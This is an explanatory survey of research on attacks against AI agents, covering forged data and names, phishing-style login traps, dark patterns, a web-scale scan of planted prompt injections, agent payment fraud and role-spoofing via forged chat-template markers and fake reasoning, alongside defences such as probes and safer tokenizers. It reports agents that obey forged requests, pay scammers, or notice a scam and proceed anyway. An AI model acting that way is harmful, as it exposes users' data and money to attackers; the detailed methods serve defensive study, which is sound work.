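Attackers can forge names in the same way. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to apply only the fix recommended by a project's maintainer. An attacker posts a GitHub comment containing text that looks like a second comment, with a maintainer's name and role. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the forgery. By default these agents ask for approval before they run a command, but the explanation they give the user also attributes the fix to the maintainer. Choi and colleagues also forged a record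 of the agent's own work, so that it approved a code change as if it had already read the code. All of these were demonstrations on released products, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports.

SQL injection depends on exact punctuation, so programmers can block it by marking an attacker's quotation marks as ordinary text. That defense doesn't work against forged data aimed at a model, because the model can accept text that only resembles the real format. When Choi and colleagues replaced the real punctuation in forged records with curly quotation marks, or even dollar signs, GPT-5.2 still accepted the false data in 36% to 43% of cases. Across six models, the standard version of the attack worked in 31% to 43% of tests on structured records, such as emails and calendar entries, and in 33% to 100% of tests on web page buttons.

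### Why command detectors miss false data

Choi and colleagues then ran a GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking and other tools. With no added defences, 0.2% of the 935 attacks based on planted instructions succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the 108 attacks based on false data. Developers had trained the model to resist commands in outside text, but that training gave little protection against a false sender or number.

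Adding Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that detects injected instructions, hardly helped. It caught 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks, because a data attack, such as a false name in a name field, contains no command to detect.

The researchers also tried AlignmentCheck, which uses a model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and flagged the other 14 for human review, only one of them for the right reason. The actions did fit the request; for example, an agent summarizing reviews would normally click "Read More".

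Random identifiers lowered the attacks' success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. The identifiers don't help when the attacker adds a fake payment to a list and the agent adds up the whole list. A much stricter system that tracks where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its tasks.

### Two earlier studies

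Two older results have higher success rates, but both mix false facts with orders. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, November 2024) reported that agents clicked a pop-up on an average of 86% of the steps where one was on the screen. This rate doesn't measure how many tasks went wrong. The pop-ups told the agent where to click, and their headlines summarized the user's request, which a real attacker would rarely know. When the researchers had a model guess the request from the screen instead, the success rate fell to between 8% and 54%, depending on the set-up.

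With LoginTrap, attackers no longer need to know the request. Agents have also become fairly good at avoiding ordinary pop-up advertisements. In *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025), five agents avoided them 66% to 100% of the time, compared with 86% for people. Those pop-ups were much less tailored to the task than the ones from 2024, so the results don't show progress against the same attack.

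The other study is *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, February 2025). The researchers, mostly at Columbia University, set up a site for a made-up refrigerator and advertised it on Reddit. They tested Anthropic's Computer Use agent, which had the user's card number. The agent revealed private details such as card numbers and addresses in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but in none of 10 when the researchers gave it the link directly.

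Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust well-known platforms. That may partly explain the result, but the Reddit post also told the agent to go to the site and complete the user's request there. The direct link came without that instruction, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect came from trust in Reddit and how much from the instruction. Newer models appear much more careful with card details, judging by the 2% in ScamWorld, although that test used different sites and no planted instructions. They are still fairly willing to pay a fraudster.

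### Would a person do better?

The best comparisons between people and agents come from research on dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as buying an extra item that was already in the basket. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that these designs worked on agents in 60% to 79% of 600 generated tasks, and on people in 31%. Neither agents nor people made the unwanted choice on versions of the same pages without dark patterns.

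The SusBench team found almost no overall difference. They added dark patterns to 55 live shopping sites and tested 29 people and five agents.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people | Avoided by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |
| Preselected options | 44% | 13–37% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Disguised advertisements | 60% | 45–84% |
| Pop-up advertisements | 86% | 66–100% |
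| All nine types tested | 68% | 62–68% |

Part of the disagreement may come from how Cuvin and colleagues made their pages. An agent tried each design first, and a program used the result to make the design harder, which could have biased the test against agents. But agents also did worse than people on 100 pages from real websites, which weren't made this way. The people in SusBench were young and well educated, and shopped online every week, so they were not an easy group to beat.

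Nobody ran the same comparison for the scam sites in ScamWorld, but the agents there fell for scams they could recognize, which seems less typical of people. Asked directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. In 45% of the cases where they were fooled, they had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Their usual reason for continuing was that the user had asked for the task, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay an unexpected fee. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* (2026) takes its title from the same failure to stop after detecting a scam, which Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* also describes.

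Fake login pages are mostly ordinary phishing aimed at AI agents instead of people. The bait is the same, and the best remedy is still to check the domain before entering a password. Ordinary software can do this without relying on the model's judgment, as many password managers already do. It is less clear what the equivalent of training people to spot scams would be, because the models can usually spot them already. Even so, when Wu and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning that some sites might be scams on three of the models, it reduced deception by 24 percentage points and lowered completion of tasks on legitimate sites by 3 points.

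The reply doesn't work for forged page data. A person reading the shopping page would see a strange line of text in a review and a real "Buy Now" button elsewhere, and would have no reason to confuse the two. Checking the domain wouldn't protect the agent either, because the shop is genuine.

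## What a scan of 1.2 billion URLs found on the public web

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. Khodayari and colleagues searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for injections that other people had planted, and gathered more examples from two other sources. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Very few try to steal anything. Most seem to come from site owners who object to AI companies copying their pages, or who want to catch bots.

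### How the search worked

The main source was Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Its October 2025 snapshot covered 24.8 million hosts, which are named servers such as www.example.com and are roughly equivalent to sites. The researchers searched the snapshot for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches by hand.

Hand checks are necessary because most pages with such phrases are harmless. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) searched the same archive and found that most of its early matches were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

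In Common Crawl alone, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 hosts, an average of 42 per affected host. About one host in 87,000 (0.00115%) was affected, so an agent that opened sites at random would almost never encounter an injection. Real agents follow links and search results, which attackers can influence, so their actual risk could be much higher or lower than this.

The other 3,312 injections came from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. The researchers used them to collect more examples, not to estimate how common injections are. Censys and Shodan supplied about a fifth of the injections but most of the 2,042 hosts in the full collection, so percentages of that collection don't apply to the web as a whole.

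### Who planted the instructions, and why

About 78% of the injections were in a site's own content, which suggests the operator put them there. Another 20% were in material that third parties placed on a hosting platform. Only 1.4% came from user interactions, the category that would include the kind of Reddit comment used against Comet.

The researchers grouped injections with similar meanings, and two researchers independently labelled the groups by aim. One injection could have several aims, so the counts for each aim add up to more than 15,387.

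| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endlessly repeated text |
| Content protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this page or reuse it |
| Bot detection | 3,096 | 245 | Include a certain phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise this product, or cite this page |
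| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's instructions or secret keys |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the same sites often do both. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 have disruptive instructions, and at least 1,617 of those must also have instructions that protect content. One page tells the model to return random numbers, then declares that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up all their intellectual property. Its owner seems annoyed about scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A small number of disruptive injections, 157 by the researchers' count, are more aggressive and contain commands, such as one to delete every file on a computer.

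Some websites use prompt injection to detect bots. A job advertisement might tell any AI writing an application to begin with a phrase that no human applicant would use, so the employer can spot automated applications. Some sites go further and set up honeypots, decoys meant to attract and reveal intruders. One honeypot tells the agent to open a certain address and include its model's name and the answer to a sum. If a request arrives with the right answer, the site's owner knows that a language model read the page and followed the instruction.

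The injections about reputation are mostly advertising, written to make AI search tools recommend a product, treat a page as the authority on its subject, or write only favourable reviews. Forty-eight of them promote a job candidate, for example with instructions for screening software to give the candidate full marks and take points off everyone else.

Only 13 injections are attempts to obtain data, and some of these may be jokes. One is an instruction for the model to email a copy of its prompt data along with a limerick about cheese.

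### Hidden placement and recurring templates

About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers never display. The most common place is an HTTP header, a line of information, such as the page's format, that a server sends before the page itself. Headers contain 7,887 of the injections, just over half. Some site owners have started adding headers with names like "X-AI" that contain instructions for language models.

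Many of the rest are in comments in the page's code or in structured data, a machine-readable description of the page that search engines use. Even the injections in the ordinary body of a page are rarely visible. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of 4,608. Site owners had hidden 2,703 with methods such as tiny type, text that matched the background colour, or overlapping elements. Most of the others had disappeared, either because the page had changed or because the site showed something different to an automated browser.

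Placing instructions in headers makes sense for site owners who want to reach scrapers, which download everything a server sends. It is less suited to attacking an AI browser, because an agent that works from the displayed page, as a tree of elements or a screenshot, would probably never receive the headers.

The dates also suggest that AI browsers were not the original target. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. Those injections were in place by about October 2024, before Comet or Atlas came out.

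Much of the injected text is copied. Ignoring small differences, such as whether the model should write about a tiger or a unicorn, the researchers sorted the injections into 363 templates. Of these, 54 account for 95% of the injections, and the most common one appears 3,504 times. The researchers suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by blocking these few templates. That would help against the injections they found, but they searched for set phrases, so the results were bound to be repetitive.

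### How often models obeyed

To test whether these injections work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages they came from. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer to check whether the model had followed the injection.

The simplest form was plain text, with all the page's code removed. The second was a snapshot, a structured outline of the page as the browser displays it. The third was the page's HTML code, including comments and styling. The last was the full response from the server, including the headers.

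| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

A restaurant's web page might contain an instruction hidden in an HTML comment, which visitors don't see. If a model receives the raw HTML, the comment markers show that the instruction was hidden. Software that converts the page to plain text may remove those markers but keep the instruction. The instruction then looks like ordinary text about the restaurant, so the model has less reason to treat it as suspicious.

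Part of the difference arises because HTML and full server responses are very long, and some models ran out of room in their context windows before they could answer, which doesn't count as resisting the attack. The snapshot gives a fairer comparison with plain text because few of its trials failed, and the rate still fell from 3.9% with plain text to 1.1% with the snapshot. Structure doesn't protect against every attack, though. Choi and colleagues got agents to click the wrong button by forging entries in this kind of outline.

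The three smallest models followed the injection most often, in 8% of their plain-text trials. The two closed commercial models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed it in 5 of 800 trials across all four forms, and a quarter of their answers flagged it. In six trials across the study, a model flagged the injection but still followed it, in one case by switching to German.

The injections came from real pages, but these are laboratory results. The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the trials cannot show how often an injection would make a web agent click, send or pay. The low rates also come from tests of mostly crude injections, many of them written to spoil a scraper's output.

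### What Google and the security companies found

Google compared several of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, each with two to three billion pages, and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Software first searched for common injection phrases, then Google's model Gemini checked whether the text fitted the rest of the page, and finally people reviewed the results. Google did not publish the counts, so this could be a rise from a few dozen or a few thousand.

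Most of what Google found was harmless or commercial. Some site owners had hidden prank instructions, such as one to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include useful context. One site sent AI readers to a page that streams text forever, presumably to waste their resources. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025.

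*Hidden prompts in HTML*, an undated post by the web data company Dataprovider.com, puts the start of the growth much earlier. In the company's records, the number of sites containing one well-known injection phrase was stable until June 2024, then jumped in July and kept growing through 2025. The post links the jump to the spread of AI browsers, but the two it names, Atlas and Comet, came out about a year or more after the jump.

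Palo Alto Networks' *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the security company's research team, Unit 42, gives a more alarming account. It describes 13 cases from the company's monitoring of web traffic and concludes that attackers are actively using the technique. In the most convincing case, a page advertises sunglasses as military technology, with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contains hidden instructions for any AI that reviews advertisements to approve it. The scammer repeated these instructions 24 times, hiding them from people and filters in various ways. Palo Alto Networks calls this the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but also writes that it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed system.

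Several of the other cases look much less like organised crime. One page has a hidden comment with an instruction for the AI to delete its database. Palo Alto Networks rates this as critical, but it bases its ratings on what the page's author wanted, not on how likely an agent is to obey. Google saw similar text and thought it unlikely to succeed. Google's description seems to fit most of the 13 cases better, although the sunglasses page and a fake betting site were clearly meant to deceive people for money.

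The two larger studies also differ on how much of the text is hidden. Palo Alto Networks found that visible text was the most common delivery method, at 38%, whereas under 2% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were visible. More than half of their collection was in headers, and Palo Alto Networks gathered its pages differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole web.

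Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples from live sites, including attempts at financial fraud and the theft of access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint thought that templates shared between sites pointed to organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition and did not take it as evidence of coordination. People copy jokes and anti-scraping notices from each other, so repeated wording alone isn't enough to show whether sites are coordinated.

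### What a search for phrases misses

Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all started their searches from known phrases, so careless attackers were much easier to find than careful ones. The restructuring email used against ChatGPT contained no such phrase, and neither would a false notice that users must log in to continue. An attacker who writes new text for a particular company or task would probably escape all three searches. Khodayari and colleagues therefore present their count as a minimum and note that they may have missed injections in other languages, in disguised text or in images.

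The same limit affects the finding that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task. The paper recommends that defenders look for such attempts first. But many of the best-known injection phrases are orders to abandon the task, so a search for known phrases would find mostly these even if subtler attacks were common.

The sunglasses page shows how attackers can hide familiar commands from a search. Besides plain copies of its message, the page had versions with invisible characters between the letters, versions in other languages, and encoded versions that the browser decoded only after the page had loaded. A scam page without the plain copies would be much harder to find.

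Common Crawl also skips pages that require a login and sites that refuse its crawler, which leaves out most social media. This is a serious gap because comments let strangers plant text on sites that users already trust, so the 1.4% figure for injections from user interactions is probably too low. Emails and shared documents are missing too, because they are not on the public web. A malicious site can also use cloaking, which means showing the injection only to AI agents, in which case Common Crawl would store the harmless version.

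Some dangerous pages may contain no injection. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found unclaimed references in llms.txt files on 120 domains. Sites publish these files as guides for AI systems. If a guide tells an agent to install something from a name that nobody has registered, a criminal can register the name and supply malware. The guide's author meant no harm, so there is no suspicious wording to search for.

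### Pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described pages whose injections were much better suited to web agents than the typical one. One page, part of an attempted fraud, is made to look like the documentation for a Python software library.

1. The attacker fills the page with terms that programmers search for when software fails to install, so that the page ranks highly in search results.
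2. A coding agent looks for a solution to an error and opens the page.
3. Text positioned off the screen tells the agent that the error will go away if it buys a developer key for $3. The page's structured data repeats the claim and links to a card payment page.
4. The agent pays by card, or sends about the same amount in cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page produces a fake key.

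The page presents the payment as a normal step in the agent's task, much as LoginTrap did with its login button. People can fall for it too, because the visible page offers the same key for sale. Zscaler, a security company, traced the page to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site.

Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and tested it with 26 models in a sealed-off environment. The agent paid when it ran on two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash. No real money was involved, although Zscaler describes the result as "measurable real-world impact". The agent had no spending limit and was instructed to act independently, which made the fraud easier than it would be against a product that asks before paying. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it tried each model. The test does show that a page already online could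 get some fairly recent models to pay when there were no payment safeguards.

A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems to rank the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they also had the real one for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

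Zscaler's list of related sites includes a running blog that tried to make agents buy a pair of shoes and was also one of Palo Alto Networks' 13 cases. The two companies were therefore looking at parts of the same operation, and their reports shouldn't count as separate evidence of how widespread payment fraud is.

Criminals may soon need less skill to make such pages. In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported that people on closed criminal forums were developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the tools cost $150 a month and could hide commands in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. The advertisements are evidence that sellers expect demand, but they don't establish that the tools work or that any buyer has used them successfully.

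### No confirmed losses

None of these reports identifies a person or organisation that lost money or data because an agent obeyed text on a public page. The closest thing to evidence of such a loss is that the cryptocurrency wallet in the Python fraud had received payments. But the payments were larger than the amount specified on the page, and Zscaler suggests the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier frauds.

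Zscaler's report does not support the claim in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) that the two campaigns resulted in "financial losses". The OECD document is an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, and its summary is labelled as AI-generated.

Zscaler's Amit Banker said in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that the attackers may have chosen prices of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Such small losses could easily go unreported, since a user who later found a $3 charge for a developer key might take it for a normal cost of the work.

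## Page text that imitates the user: the role-spoofing experiments

Most injections on the public web are crude orders, and recent models ignore nearly all of them. An attacker has a better chance if the order looks like the user's next message. If the model mistakes it for one, its training to obey users and distrust web pages works in the attacker's favour. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues call this role spoofing in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). In October 2026 they reported that it worked on every model they tried, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

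### How software marks who is speaking

A chat template is a set of formatting rules that shows where each message in the context window begins and who sent it. Each message starts with a special token, a marker with its own reserved number in the model's vocabulary. The role name follows as an ordinary word, such as "user" or "tool", and another special token ends the message.

In the restaurant booking, the restaurant's page arrives as one tool message. Suppose a review on the page contains the characters programmers use to write the opening marker, followed by the word "user" and a request to forward the user's emails. To a person reading the log, this would look like the start of a new message. But the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, should split the attacker's characters into several ordinary tokens and produce the reserved number only where the template itself adds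 a marker.

The model can then reliably find out who wrote any passage by looking back to the last genuine boundary token and reading the role name after it. For the order in the review, that name is "tool". Edelman and colleagues proved that a tiny two-layer network can do this for any conversation up to a set length. In their construction, the first layer records whether each token comes right after a genuine boundary token, and the second finds the latest user or tool label that does.

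This only works if the software keeps genuine markers out of outside text. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's warning that tokenizers often turn typed characters into the real special token, which Karpathy compared to SQL injection. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and could forge a marker in all of them under the default settings. The setting that developers usually recommend as a fix still left 57% open to forgery, because it misses many of the markers around tool calls and tool results.

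### Content and structure

Models seem to rely on two easier cues instead. One is content, since short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools. The other is structure, meaning anything that looks like a message boundary, whether or not the special tokens are genuine. Both cues are almost always right in ordinary training data, so a model can learn them and never need the reliable method.

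Ye and colleagues studied how the content of a text can lead a model to mistake who it came from, an error they call role confusion. They measured it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the numbers a model computes internally for each token. To train the probes, they put identical web text under each role label, so the probes could learn only what the label changed inside the model. They then relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open-weight models, the probes still gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user.

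This internal signal also predicted which attacks would succeed. The researchers hid the same request to upload a secret file in web pages, introducing it in 212 different ways. Some introductions just stated that the next text was from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the user signal was weakest and 70% of the time when it was strongest.

Attackers can imitate the model's own reasoning in the same way. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, then act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues added fake reasoning to harmful requests and got six OpenAI models to comply about 60% of the time, although these models refused nearly all the requests without it. The reasoning could be absurd, such as claiming that the model may help because the user is wearing a green shirt. When the researchers rewrote the same arguments in a different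 style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) used chat templates to forge a system message and a user message around a malicious instruction, then placed them in a tool result. In AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Choi and colleagues used to test false data, this raised the average success rate on six open-weight models from 5% to 32%. The attacker doesn't always need to know the target's template. GPT-4o's is secret, but forging the template of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 6% to 40%. No template got above about 10% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deleting known markers from tool results is not a dependable defence, because the attack still succeeded more often than plain text after the researchers randomly altered a tenth of each template's characters.

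Edelman and colleagues tested the effects of misleading content and fake markers separately. They gave models a conversation, picked out a few words and asked whether they came from a tool result. In one version, they combined several real messages into one, so that only the content was misleading. In the other, they filled the messages with random web text and added fake markers. Fake markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The results depended on the wording of the question, so they show that models differ but don't reliably rank them.

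An instruction's position also matters. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions. When two were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. The message's real role mattered surprisingly little. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, every model followed the operator's policy less often when it was in a genuine system or developer message than when it was in a user message and labelled in the text as the operator's.

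### The same request from a user and an attacker

When a model ignores an injected request, it may have recognized the forgery, or it may just be unwilling to do the task. Edelman and colleagues distinguished these explanations by measuring how often the model carried out the same malicious tasks for the real user. They used AgentDojo's email, calendar and file tasks and, for each model, randomly picked more than a hundred pairs of one ordinary and one malicious task.

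In the control runs, the user asked for the ordinary task and, once the agent had finished, for the malicious one. In the injection runs, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and the malicious request was in a tool result. The injected text imitated the rest of a conversation:

1. A fake marker appears to end the tool result.
2. A fake reply from the model makes the user's original task look finished.
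3. A fake user message asks the model to repeat its tool call and then do the malicious task.
4. A fake tool call and the beginning of a fake tool result follow. The genuine marker that ends the real tool result now appears to end the fake one.

| Model | Did the task for the user | Did the task when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
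| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Claude Opus 4.8 carried out 34.8% of the malicious tasks when the user requested them and 22.0% when an attacker forged the request, so it obeyed the attacker 63% as often as the user. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% for the user and 29.7% for the attacker, a ratio of 104%. That difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that Opus 5 obeys attackers more often than users. It left about 70% of the tasks undone whoever asked.

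This looks odd next to Anthropic's report that Opus 5's largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Ye and colleagues offer a possible explanation, arguing that models resist injections mainly by recognizing familiar attacks, not by working out where text came from. Such a model could do very well against familiar attacks and still mistake an unfamiliar forgery for a message from its user.

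Many AgentDojo attacks are also plainly malicious, such as forwarding a security code to a stranger and deleting the email it came in. Edelman and colleagues therefore built a second testbed in which the user's task and the attacker's task came from the same pool of 24, covering bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. For example, the user's task might be to read the latest email and add any meeting to the calendar, and the attacker's to forward an email. The attack worked over 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro (72.5%), and every time on GPT-5.4, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Gemini's AgentDojo ratio of 96% suggests that it isn't resistant in general. Opus 4.8 shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because it gives more weight to where a request came from when the request looks harmful.

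### Tools that escape special characters

Both tests let the attacker insert any text into a tool result. The software passed this text to the model unchanged, except that it never converted any of it into genuine special tokens. Many real tools also escape certain characters, replacing line breaks, quotation marks and the like with codes so that outside text cannot easily imitate the surrounding format. AgentDojo itself normally does this by writing tool results in YAML, a common format for structured data.

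Edelman and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with escaping on two models. GPT-5.4's ratio was 87% with YAML and 83% with JSON, another common format. The attack failed on Opus 5 with YAML but reached a ratio of 84% with JSON. These three figures each have a margin of error of about eight to ten points. Escaping helped, but whether it stopped the attack depended on the format and the model. The researchers did not report retests of the other four models.

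All of these results come from the laboratory, where attacks were probably easier than they would be on the open web. The fake reply has to look like an answer to the user's request, and an attacker who plants one in a restaurant review has to guess what that request will be.

### When genuine markers get through

The tokenizer problem in open-weight models makes role spoofing even easier. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They put a forged system message in a tool result and encoded its markers either as special tokens or as ordinary tokens, keeping the visible text identical. Llama-3.1-8B called the attacker's tool in 98% of cases with special tokens and 40% with ordinary tokens. The gap was between 39 and 66 percentage points on three of the four model families.

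The exception was Qwen3-8B, with a gap of at most 8 points. It writes out its reasoning first, which apparently let it recognize from the text alone that the fake message was a message. With reasoning turned off, the gap grew to 50 points.

Fixing the tokenizer may not solve most of the problem, because attackers can adapt. Zhan and colleagues searched for alternative spellings of the markers and got back to within 2 to 12 points of the original success rate. On three of the four models, the best replacement was an ordinary token that the model represents similarly to the real marker.

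Yang and colleagues designed a tokenizer that cannot produce a genuine role marker from outside text. It leaves the text intact and barely affects accuracy on ordinary tasks. Used alone, it only reduced the average success rate of forged user messages across five models from 99.9% to 93%. Forged messages with a misspelled marker worked just as well.

The tokenizer helped more when the developer had also told the model to treat the incoming text as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that one-sentence instruction cut the success rate of a plain injection to 4%, but a forged message with genuine markers still succeeded 98% of the time. Removing the genuine markers lowered that rate to 50%.

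### Training against fake content

Developers already train models to resist injections. To see why this might not stop role spoofing, Edelman and colleagues reproduced the training process in miniature, using small networks and artificial conversations made of random tokens. Each role used some tokens more than others, so a message's content gave a clue to its sender. The correct reply to a user also differed from the correct reply to a tool, so the researchers could tell from a network's prediction whether it seemed to be answering a user or a tool.

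1. In the first stage, which imitated training on raw internet text, 90% of the conversations had no markers at all. The rest had ordinary tokens as markers.
2. In the second stage, genuine special tokens marked every message.
3. In the third stage, half of the conversations included messages with the wrong role's typical content. The networks had to learn to answer according to the true role.

After the second stage, the networks handled normal conversations almost perfectly, and fake content worked as an attack but fake markers did not. After the third stage, the reverse was true. An attack that combined the two worked after either stage, though slightly less well after the third.

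The networks' attention patterns, which show how much each earlier token influences a prediction, help explain the change. Before the third stage, the networks attended mostly to nearby content. Afterwards, they attended to the latest role name at the start of what looked like a message. Fake markers never appeared in the second or third stage, so training didn't penalize a network for treating them as real.

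The researchers then tested whether a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, could identify who sent a given passage. At first it was wrong in every case with an injection. After training against fake content, it got every new example of fake content right, but it got none right when the attacker used Qwen's own marker style and only 36% with other marker styles. A second copy, trained against fake markers, got all the fake markers right and none of the fake content.

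Training on both kinds of attack might close both gaps, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist every attack in their paper. But they doubt that adding examples will teach a model the reliable method, so a new style of forgery could still work. Ye and colleagues warn that a model that learns to suspect anything that sounds like a user giving an order may also become suspicious of its real user.

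### Detecting the confusion inside the model

The software that runs an agent always knows the true role of each message, so it can catch role spoofing if it can also tell which role the model has assigned to the text. Ye and colleagues had suggested using their probes for this but had not tested the idea.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect injections by asking the model. After a tool result, the user quoted part of it and asked, "Did I send this to you?" This caught every injection until they added a line to the attack telling the model to say that everything came from a tool. Detection then fell to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B. Asking about every passage would also take a lot of computation.

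They then trained linear probes to tell tool text from other text. The training conversations had a normal sequence of messages, but the messages were random tokens, so the probes couldn't learn how users or tools sound. The detector flags a tool result if the probe classifies any token in it as part of a user's or the model's own message, so long stretches of harmless text can't dilute the signal.

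On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the attacks, including those that had got past the direct question, with no false alarms. They did better than both probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues and probes trained on actual injections. The test included only attacks that had fooled the model at least once in eight tries, which is reasonable, since the others did no harm.

The probes raised no false alarms on 2,156 harmless samples, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in 700, which would be a nuisance for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day. An innocent web page that reproduces a chat transcript would be a harder test than ordinary tool results. The probes need access to the model's internal numbers, so only the vendor, or someone running an open-weight model, can use them. They detect only role spoofing and are not designed to catch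 the false login notice or the stranger's bank account, which work without imitating the user.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the AI security company Operant AI tried a role probe as a detector for injections in general, with much weaker results. They adapted the probes of Ye and colleagues to measure how closely outside text resembled a system message, and compared them with four other methods. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random attack above a random harmless text, so guessing would score 0.5. The role probe scored 0.71 on one model and 0.77 on the other. For attacks that succeeded, it scored 0.82 and 0.80.

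The higher scores make sense, because a model can notice an attack and still obey it. Gupta and Tembey describe an earlier experiment in which a probe flagged 634 injections read by Qwen3-8B. In 47% of those cases, the model recognized the risk in writing but did nothing to protect the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. When the system message and the user conflicted, the model followed the system message only 10% of the time, even though probes could detect a signal about the conflict inside the model. A detector that looks for signs of an attack may therefore flag many attacks that do no harm, while a role probe looks for the mistake that makes role spoofing work.

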